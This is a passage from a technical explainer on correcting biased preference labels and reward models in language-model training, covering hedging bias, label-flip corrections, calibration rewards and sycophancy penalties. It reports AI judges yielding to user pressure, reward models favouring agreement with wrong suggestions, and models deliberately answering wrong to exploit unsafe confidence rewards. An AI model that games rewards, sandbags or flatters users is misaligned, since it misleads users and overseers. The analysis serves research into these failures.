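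Reliability here means agreement with an inferred consensus, and the method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. A shared dislike of hedges breaks that assumption. An annotator who looks everything up might match the consensus on 90% of ordinary pairs, as everyone else does. But in 30% of her pairs, a confident tone has misled nine in ten of the others, and she disagrees with the consensus. Her measured reliability falls to 63%, while theirs stays at 90%. In a simplified version with only two possible votes, the log-odds weight of a vote is ln(0.63/0.37) = 0.53 for her and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for each of them. Her vote counts about a quarter as much as theirs because she was right on the pairs where most of them were misled.

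Filtering on simple agreement has the same flaw, because it keeps pairs where every annotator made the same mistake and drops pairs where someone caught it. Developers could avoid penalizing annotators who are right to disagree by scoring each annotator's reliability on pairs with verified answers, including some where the correct answer is hedged and the wrong one isn't.

### Correcting the loss for random flips

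Developers can also keep every label and correct the loss for the errors they expect. Let e be the chance that a recorded label is the reverse of the true one, and assume it is the same for every pair. Write L(y) for the ordinary loss on label y and L(−y) for the loss on the opposite label. The goal is a corrected loss C that, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true label:

(1 − e) × C(y) + e × C(−y) = L(y)

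(1 − e) × C(−y) + e × C(y) = L(−y)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtract. C(−y) cancels, and (1 − e)² − e² simplifies to 1 − 2e, so

C(y) = ((1 − e) × L(y) − e × L(−y)) / (1 − 2e)

If Astana is the true winner and already leads Almaty by two points, the ordinary loss is 0.13 when the label is Astana and 2.13 when it is Almaty. With a label error rate of e = 10%, the corrected losses are −0.12 and 2.38. Their expected value is 0.9 × −0.12 + 0.1 × 2.38 = 0.13, which equals the ordinary loss on the true label. At e = 50%, the correction's denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information about the true winner.

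Robust DPO (rDPO) is based on this idea. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares rDPO and several other methods with its own. rDPO does not correct for annotators' dislike of hedges. In an earlier example, random misclicks on 20% of pairs reduced the plain answers' win rate from 55% to 53%. Correcting for the misclicks restores the rate to 55%, which still includes the annotators' full bias against hedges.

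When flips depend on wording, the correction can even push the wrong way. In the earlier set of 1,000 mixed pairs, hedged answers should win 500, but annotators wrongly reverse 10% of those wins, leaving 450. The overall flip rate is 5%. Correcting for a uniform 5% gives

(0.45 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10) = 44.4%

which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 45%. The right correction would divide 0.45 by 0.9, because only the hedged answers' wins are at risk. But that requires knowing which labels annotators tend to reverse and how often, and votes alone can't supply those facts.

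### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that every pair has the same flip rate. If p is the model's probability for the recorded preference without flips, and ε is the flip probability for that particular pair, the probability of the recorded label is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Logistic regression estimates ε, the probability that a pair's label is flipped, from the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is to the model, and the gap between the answers' rewards. Training alternates between updating these estimates and updating the language model. A pair with ε = 50% has no influence on the language model, and above 50% training favours the answer that the label rejected.

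With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback flipped, the small model Pythia-1B picked the better answer in 71% of clean test pairs using this method, compared with 52% using ordinary DPO and 48% using rDPO. But the researchers generated these flips artificially from features of the text, flipping every pair above a threshold, so there was a regular pattern to learn. Without added flips, accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but an AI evaluator still preferred the model's answers to the starting model's 67% of the time.

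The method has no feature for hedging. Its existing features ignore the order of the two answers, so they record that the lengths differ but not which answer is longer. A hedging feature built the same way would give every mixed pair the same flip rate and recreate the 44.4% problem. To avoid this, the feature would have to record which answer contains the hedge and whether that answer won.

Even then, nobody could tell from the votes whether annotators were biased or the responses really differed in quality. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip estimates converge, but their proof assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences. Somebody has to establish separately what the true preferences about hedging are.

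### Using a small trusted set

A small set of carefully checked labels can provide that outside evidence. Suppose an AI judge picks the plain answer in 60% of 10,000 mixed pairs. On another 200 pairs, the judge picks the plain answer in 62% and experts pick it in 50%. The judge therefore picks the plain answer 12 points too often, and subtracting this from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 48% for the large set.

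Researchers call this approach prediction-powered inference. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply it to training, correcting each update to the model instead of a percentage. Every step uses three gradients, or directions for changing the model: one from trusted labels, one from cheap labels on the same examples, and one from cheap labels on a much larger set. The update is

(1 − a − b) × cheap labels on the small set + a × trusted labels + b × cheap labels on the large set

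Setting a to 1 removes the cheap labels' bias completely, but the small trusted set then makes the updates noisy. Setting a to 0 leaves all the bias. When the large set is very large, the best compromise is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the cheap labels' bias, n is the number of trusted examples and S is the noise per trusted example that the cheap labels can't explain. If B² and S/n are equal, a is 0.5. With four times as many trusted examples, it rises to 0.8. ABC-Align adjusts both a and b during training.

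The most relevant test used weaker reward models as sources of cheap labels. Their disagreements with the dataset's own labels tended to involve verbosity and formatting. Only 5% of the examples kept their original labels. The figures show how often the new reward model preferred the right answer in unseen pairs. "Unbiased correction" is an earlier method, PP-SSL, that fixes a at 1.

| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with original labels | Trusted labels only | Both, uncorrected | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
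| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

When the cheap labels were poor, mixing them in without correction did worse than using the trusted labels alone. ABC-Align did best in every row. But the last row is odd, because labels that agree with the truth only half the time shouldn't add five points. Some of that gain may come from the method steadying training, or from chance.

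Frankel and colleagues treat the dataset's original labels as the truth. If the people who label a trusted set dislike hedges, the method will reproduce that bias, so trusted labels for hedging should come from people who have checked the facts. Developers also need enough of these labels. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% at the usual standard of two standard errors takes about 400 mixed pairs, and distinguishing 53% from 50% takes about 1,100. In data like Zhou and colleagues', fewer than one pair in ten would be mixed, so developers would need to select such pairs deliberately. They would then have to reweight the sample, because the method assumes that the trusted and cheap sets come from the same distribution.

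### AI judges under pressure

AI judges don't get tired, and they cost far less than people. Wu tested whether they are also harder to mislead than the human annotators, most of whom hadn't noticed when their choices were swapped. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers and gave reasons for their choices. In the next message, the experimenter thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger.

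Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some were apparently only checking the claim against the reasons they had written. When the first reply contained only a choice, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, with the largest increase in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost never accepted the claim, whether or not the first reply included reasons.

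Pressure worked much better than misattribution. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. (This figure covers 13 of the models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two.)

These results matter for AI labelling when the prompt contains somebody's opinion. They don't imply that 91% of AI labels are unreliable, because labelling normally takes a single prompt with nobody arguing back. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that could inspect the work itself. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, yet marked the job as failed after reading a false "expert" assessment. Its score fell from 0.99 to 0.70. A user's confident opinion in a conversation might influence a judge in the same way, which would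 favour answers that agree with the user.

### Whether AI judges penalise hedges

The AI judges of 2024 penalised hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* added hedges and strengtheners to answers without changing whether the answers were correct. The judges had a reference answer, so the wording should have made no difference. The table shows how often two of the judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

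| Judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

The order is the same as in human preference data, with plain answers first and hedged ones last. All five judges tested, including GPT-4o, were somewhat affected, though larger models were affected less. When judges compared a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's, adding hedges to the stronger model's answers switched over 30% of their preferences to the weaker model. These judges would be poor replacements for people checking correctness, since the human judges in the same research didn't have this bias.

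Newer judges are better in some respects, but there is less evidence about how they score hedged answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that even strong models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 still penalised hedges heavily. Current frontier models might not, and developers can easily check by giving a judge the same correct answer with and without a hedge.

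Adding more judges won't remove a bias they share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that votes in single-model juries had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for a Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for a MiniMax model. N equally correlated votes are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation) independent votes, so nine Qwen3 votes count as about 1.05 independent votes and nine MiniMax votes as about 1.4.

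### Swapping labels to favour hedges

In 10,000 pairs like those Zhou and colleagues counted, reversing about 28 labels would make hedged answers win as often as plain ones. But they warn that swapping labels to favour hedges may introduce new biases. Hedged answers are less accurate on average, so an even win rate would reward them more than their accuracy justifies.

Optimisation would also amplify any overcorrection. If hedged answers won 55% of otherwise equal comparisons, ideal training at β = 0.05 would raise the share of hedged answers from 30% to 96%. With nearly every answer hedged, readers would be no better able to spot the model's mistakes than if it never hedged.

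Developers could reverse only the labels where a fact-check shows that the hedged answer was right and the unhedged one wrong. That would correct clear mistakes without rewarding hedges for their own sake. It would not show which answer is better when both are correct and only one is hedged, because a fact-check can't determine whether the hedge was warranted.

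## Correcting the reward for stated confidence

Better labels may do little to correct stated confidence, because annotators rarely see answers with a confidence score attached. Reward models still score answers marked "Confidence: 9" higher than those marked "Confidence: 2". Several groups have therefore changed the reward by retraining the reward model, editing it or subtracting a penalty from its scores. Others have rewarded calibration directly on questions with known answers.

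### Two corrections that need no new labels

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections for the bias they had found. The first, PPO-M, retrains an existing reward model on ordinary preference pairs. Each pair becomes four texts: the chosen answer with a high and a low confidence score, and the rejected answer with a high and a low one. The loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

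Each term compares two copies of the same answer that differ only in their confidence score. The reward model learns to give a higher reward to high confidence on chosen answers and to low confidence on rejected ones. Developers then run reinforcement learning as usual, with some prompts asking for a confidence score.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, gets a reward for the remaining text, and compares this with a running average of recent rewards:

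adjusted reward = reward + w × (reward − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and w is 2. If an answer's reward is 0.5 below average, stating a confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward by 2 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.4, and stating 0.1 raises it by 0.4. If the answer's reward is 0.5 above average, stating 0.9 raises it by 0.4 and stating 0.1 lowers it by 0.4.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B answering without written reasoning, averaged over the six question sets described earlier. The last column is again an estimate, calculated as accuracy plus ECE.

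| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Estimated average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RLHF | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 95% |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 92% |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 87% |

Both methods lowered confidence with little loss of accuracy, and scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary RLHF. But AUC, the measure of discrimination, hardly changed. Subtracting a few points from every stated confidence score would have had much the same effect on these averages.

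Leng and colleagues highlight their result on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where PPO-M cut Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Higher accuracy lowers an overconfident model's ECE, so 2.73 points of the cut came from getting more answers right and only about 3.7 from stating lower confidence.

The formulas may partly explain the weak discrimination. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in confidence, so a model does best by stating 100% whenever it expects an above-average reward and 0% whenever it doesn't. PPO-M has a similar problem because, at the best fit, the score gap between high and low confidence equals the log-odds that annotators would choose the answer. High confidence therefore scores higher whenever that chance is above 50%. Neither method rewards a model most for stating 70% when the chance is 70%.

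DPO has no separate reward model, so the DPO version, CDPO, adds the two confidence terms to DPO's own loss. For Mistral 7B answering directly, average ECE was 0.40 after ordinary DPO and 0.26 after CDPO. But further training with ordinary DPO on the same answers as CDPO lowered it to 0.32, so about half of the improvement came from the extra data. CDPO also raised average AUC from 0.55 to 0.61, which the extra data alone did not.

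### Preferred answers are not always correct

The main objection to these methods is that they treat preferred answers as correct. In PPO-M and CDPO, the preferred answer is the one the annotator chose. If she picked the Almaty answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to prefer Almaty with a confidence of 9 over Almaty with a confidence of 2. The crowdworkers in the tone experiment missed most of the factual mistakes in assertive answers, so confident mistakes are among the errors most likely to be chosen. These methods would then teach a model to be confident in the wrong answers that people like.

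PPO-C treats an above-average reward as a sign of a good answer. This proxy has another weakness, because the Bradley-Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt and so doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. A poor answer to one prompt can easily score above the running average while a good answer to another scores below it.

PPO-M and PPO-C did poorly in an outside test. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on TriviaQA, a set of factual trivia questions. ECE was 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C, against 0.346 for an ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model prompted to state its confidence. The PPO-M and PPO-C models also got fewer questions right (57% and 53%, against 63%), which by itself raises ECE, so the comparison isn't like for like. But their AUCs were 0.53 and 0.54, barely better than chance.

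### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and its last layer turns that list into a score. To find the direction that corresponds to hedging, the researchers take answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They average the activations for the hedged versions, subtract the average for the direct versions, and scale the result to a length of 1. Calling this direction p, they change each new activation h to

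h_new = h − α × (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h measures how far the activation h extends along the hedging direction p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. At α = 1, all of it is removed.

Suppose the last layer is linear and gives the hedging direction a weight of −2. If a hedged answer extends 1.5 units along that direction and the direct version extends 0.5 units, hedging lowers the score by 2 points. After the edit, the direction no longer affects either score, so this part of the penalty disappears. The edit also removes anything else the reward model had encoded along that direction, including useful evidence about quality.

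The edit reduced the penalty on hedging in all five reward models. Every edited model tended to score the direct version higher when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version higher when it had ranked them wrongly. This is close to the ideal ordering that Fein and colleagues set out. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Where the original and edited models disagreed on that benchmark, GPT-5.1 judged that the answers the edited model chose expressed more uncertainty.

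Removing one fixed direction can make the preference between hedged and direct answers depend on correctness. With a linear last layer, the edit sets the average score difference between the two kinds of answer to zero, at least on the answers used to find the direction. The remaining difference varies from answer to answer, and some of that variation evidently correlates with correctness.

The choice of answers used to find the hedging direction also matters. As defined earlier, a is the reward a correct answer loses by hedging, b is the reward an incorrect one gains, and hedging raises the expected reward when a model's chance of being right is below b / (a + b). If a share q of the answers used to find the direction are correct, a zero average difference means q × a = (1 − q) × b, so the threshold b / (a + b) equals q. A developer who used mostly correct answers would therefore encourage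 hedging on nearly everything. This is a deduction from the formula, as Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on rewards with the hedging direction removed.

The reward for explicit confidence labels was harder to correct. The researchers removed one direction for each label ("low", "medium" and "high") and varied the strength of the removal, α. The table shows the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model could identify the correct answer.

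| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The full edit doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, whose label preferences had been more informative before the edit. The best edit strength differs between models, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

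This correction did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. The four newer models still favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 58% of the time, and they favored a correct one 84% to nearly 100% of the time. The researchers found no way to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. When the user is right, the answer that agrees is also the correct answer, so it isn't surprising that a reward model encodes agreement and correctness together.

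### A minimal penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues would subtract a penalty from the reward instead. They looked for the smallest change to ideal training, measured by KL divergence, that stops a model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did at the start. The solution is to train on

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. For each prompt, the right penalty is

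λ = max(0, (1/k) × ln(M_agree / M_correct))

As before, k is the optimisation pressure. M_agree is the average of e^(k × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average over its correcting answers.

If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correcting one, the penalty λ is 0.2 at any training pressure k. When rewards vary, the penalty depends on the pressure. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while one in twenty agreeing answers scores 3 and the rest score 0. The penalty is then zero at k = 1, 0.53 at k = 2 and 1.40 at k = 5, because higher pressure gives more weight to the rare high-scoring answers. A penalty tuned at low pressure would therefore be too small at higher pressure.

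Computing a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that keeps the average rate of agreement steady. They did not test either version, but Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar signal.

The method needs a detector that reliably recognises agreement and applies only where the user's belief is false. Missing even a small share of agreeing answers can undo much of the benefit. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user, the reward gap is 0.2 and k is 20. Without a penalty, ideal training raises agreement to 98%. With a penalty and a perfect detector, agreement stays at 50%. But if the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers, perhaps because they only imply agreement, training pushes the model towards those answers and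 agreement rises to 86%.

The same derivation would work for hedging, with A marking answers that contain no hedge. Common hedges are much easier to detect than agreement. But the penalty would only keep hedging at the starting model's rate, which may have been wrong, and would not move hedges to the answers where they are warranted.

### Fixing one bias can feed another

Reward models used to favour long answers, so developers curated the training data. Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models with padded answers to mathematics problems and found that several now favour short answers instead. This matters for confidence because expressing doubt takes extra words.

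In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested how a length correction affects a trained model. They ran reinforcement learning on Llama 3.2 3B with the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
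| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. A developer who checked only those two results would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

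Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. That is plausible, because the hedge in the earlier test adds about nine tokens, which would lower the reward by 0.72 points under the strongest penalty, more than three times the reward gap in the earlier hedging example. But confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, so most of the new overconfidence may come from the model becoming less accurate without lowering its confidence to match. Rates of sycophancy did not change significantly.

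The paper also proves that ordinary reward-model benchmarks can't detect this kind of failure. Such benchmarks score a fixed collection of answers, but training moves a model towards answers that may be rare or absent in that collection. Which answers those are depends partly on the starting model, so the same correction to a reward model can succeed with one starting model and fail with another while every benchmark score stays the same. This holds even if the benchmark uses the true quality of each answer.

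Retesting a published correction for length gave a practical example. Across a whole dataset, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which is what best-of-N chooses between, three of the four newer reward models ended up with a stronger length bias than before, now in favour of short answers. The direction-removal method of Fein and colleagues did better, with improved results for four of five reward models in its test on general prompts. (Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers.)

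Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They recommend testing each correction on at least two starting models, using best-of-N or a short training run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These tests would still miss any bias that researchers did not think to measure.

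### Making the bias visible with a rubric

A conventional reward model gives one score, so developers have to run special tests to discover what it rewards. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) break the score into parts. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, including one for overstating certainty. A language model scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The researchers had a model rank answers according to the constitution, then fitted the weights to its rankings, using the 89 criteria most relevant to their experiments.

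When Gemma 3 12B did the ranking, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, a bias toward something the constitution discourages. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Gaebler and colleagues then changed the weight to a penalty, picked the highest-scoring answers from a fixed pool and fine-tuned each model on them. To test the models, they asked for ratings of a piece of writing after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings, including on a kind of text that was not in the training data.

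A rubric can also keep a bias out of the reward. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Conventional reward models passed much of this bias on to the trained models, while rubric-based ones passed on little. The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefits, so the fitted weights could not directly encode the stereotype.

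A rubric could score accuracy and hedging, which a preference label combines, as separate criteria. The fitted weight on hedging would then show how much it lowers a response's ranking beyond what accuracy explains. Gaebler and colleagues didn't run this experiment. They used rankings from AI models and adjusted weights for politics, helpfulness and sycophancy. The approach depends on the scoring model, which can count hedges but can detect overstated certainty only if it can accurately estimate how much certainty is warranted. The researchers also acknowledge that training could shift pressure onto behaviour that no criterion covers, and that they haven't tested the method in full reinforcement learning.

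### Rewards that use the right answer

When a question has a known answer, developers can judge confidence with a proper scoring rule instead of relying on annotators or a reward model. A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring stated probabilities, designed so that honest probabilities score best on average.

The Brier score, which *ConfidenceBench* used to compare models, is one example. It charges (confidence − outcome)² for each answer. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right:

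- Stating 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average.
- Stating 1.0 costs 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 on average.

For a true chance p and a stated confidence c, the average penalty is p × (1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is lowest when c equals p and the second term is zero. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in c, so it has no minimum between 0 and 1.

Used alone, though, the Brier score invites cheating. A model that names Paris as the capital of Kazakhstan and states 0% confidence pays nothing, while one that gives its best guess with an honest 70% pays 0.21. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding one point for a correct answer:

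reward = correct − (confidence − correct)², where correct is 1 or 0

If a model states its true chance p of being right, its average reward is p − p × (1 − p) = p². This is never below zero, the reward for a deliberately wrong answer, and it grows with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is less safe to combine with a reward for correctness. For stated confidence c, it gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Even with a point added for correctness, a model that is less than about 65% sure does better by deliberately answering wrongly with almost no confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a safe combination must be proper and must give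 at least as much for a right answer with almost no confidence as for a wrong one with almost no confidence. The Brier version meets this condition only if the Brier term has no more weight than the point for correctness. If it has double the weight, a model that has probability p of being right and states its confidence honestly gets an average reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. The paper also reports that models in real training runs with unsafe rewards chose some questions to answer wrongly.

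Their analysis connects this work to the benchmark grading proposed by Kalai and colleagues, where a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at a confidence threshold t. Averaging that scheme over all thresholds, weighted by 2 × (1 − t), gives exactly the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Other weights give rewards that are still proper but penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, models tended toward overconfidence or underconfidence, whichever their reward penalized less.

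### What calibration rewards have achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on either mathematics problems or a version of HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They compared their reward with an ordinary one that depends only on correctness. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

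| Training set and test | Base model | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 40%, 0.53 | 63%, 0.37 | 62%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, other question sets | 53%, 0.40 | 54%, 0.46 | 56%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same kind of question | 56%, 0.39 | 73%, 0.26 | 73%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics, other question sets | 48%, 0.45 | 53%, 0.49 | 51%, 0.25 |

The calibration term nearly eliminated ECE on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that reasoning.

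Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that after training for correctness alone (the middle column), average stated confidence rose from the base model's 93% or so to almost 100% on HotpotQA, and from about 95% to 99% on mathematics. This training used no preference labels, so it shows that a model can become more overconfident without annotators who dislike doubt. The experiment tested one model and measured only numerical confidence, so it doesn't show whether the model's wording also became more assertive.

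Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the logarithmic score and avoided the cheating problem in another way. Their model writes its answer first, and training changes only how it states its confidence in that answer. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. PPO-M and PPO-C had done poorly on the same test. The rise in AUC is more important than the fall in ECE because it means the model had usable information about its own mistakes and learned to report it.

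These gains carry over only partly to new subjects. In the first study, ECE was seven times as high on other question sets as on HotpotQA. In the second, training on trivia cut ECE on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11 but left it at about 0.29 on common-sense questions, although AUC improved on both. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

The bigger limit is that a person or program must be able to check the answer. These experiments used simple checks: an exact text match, a mathematical comparison or enough words in common with a reference answer. A model trained this way learns the probability that its answer will pass the check, so if the checker rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, the model learns to be underconfident about them. Advice, summaries and essays often have nothing to be checked against. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that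 an AI judge or a preference-trained reward model could judge these answers, but that would bring back the biases that ground truth avoids.

None of these rewards gives a model credit for writing "I think it's Astana" when its confidence is 60%, unless the developer first converts the phrase into a probability.

A developer would probably combine a calibration reward with a preference reward, and the two would conflict. Suppose the preference reward rises linearly with stated confidence and gives g more points for 100% than for 0%. With the Brier term included, a model whose chance of being right is p would maximize its expected reward by stating a confidence of p + g/2. If g = 0.2, a model with a 70% chance of being right would state 80%. Doubling the Brier term would halve the error, but under the condition Tan and colleagues derived, the developer would then also have to double the reward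 for correct answers.
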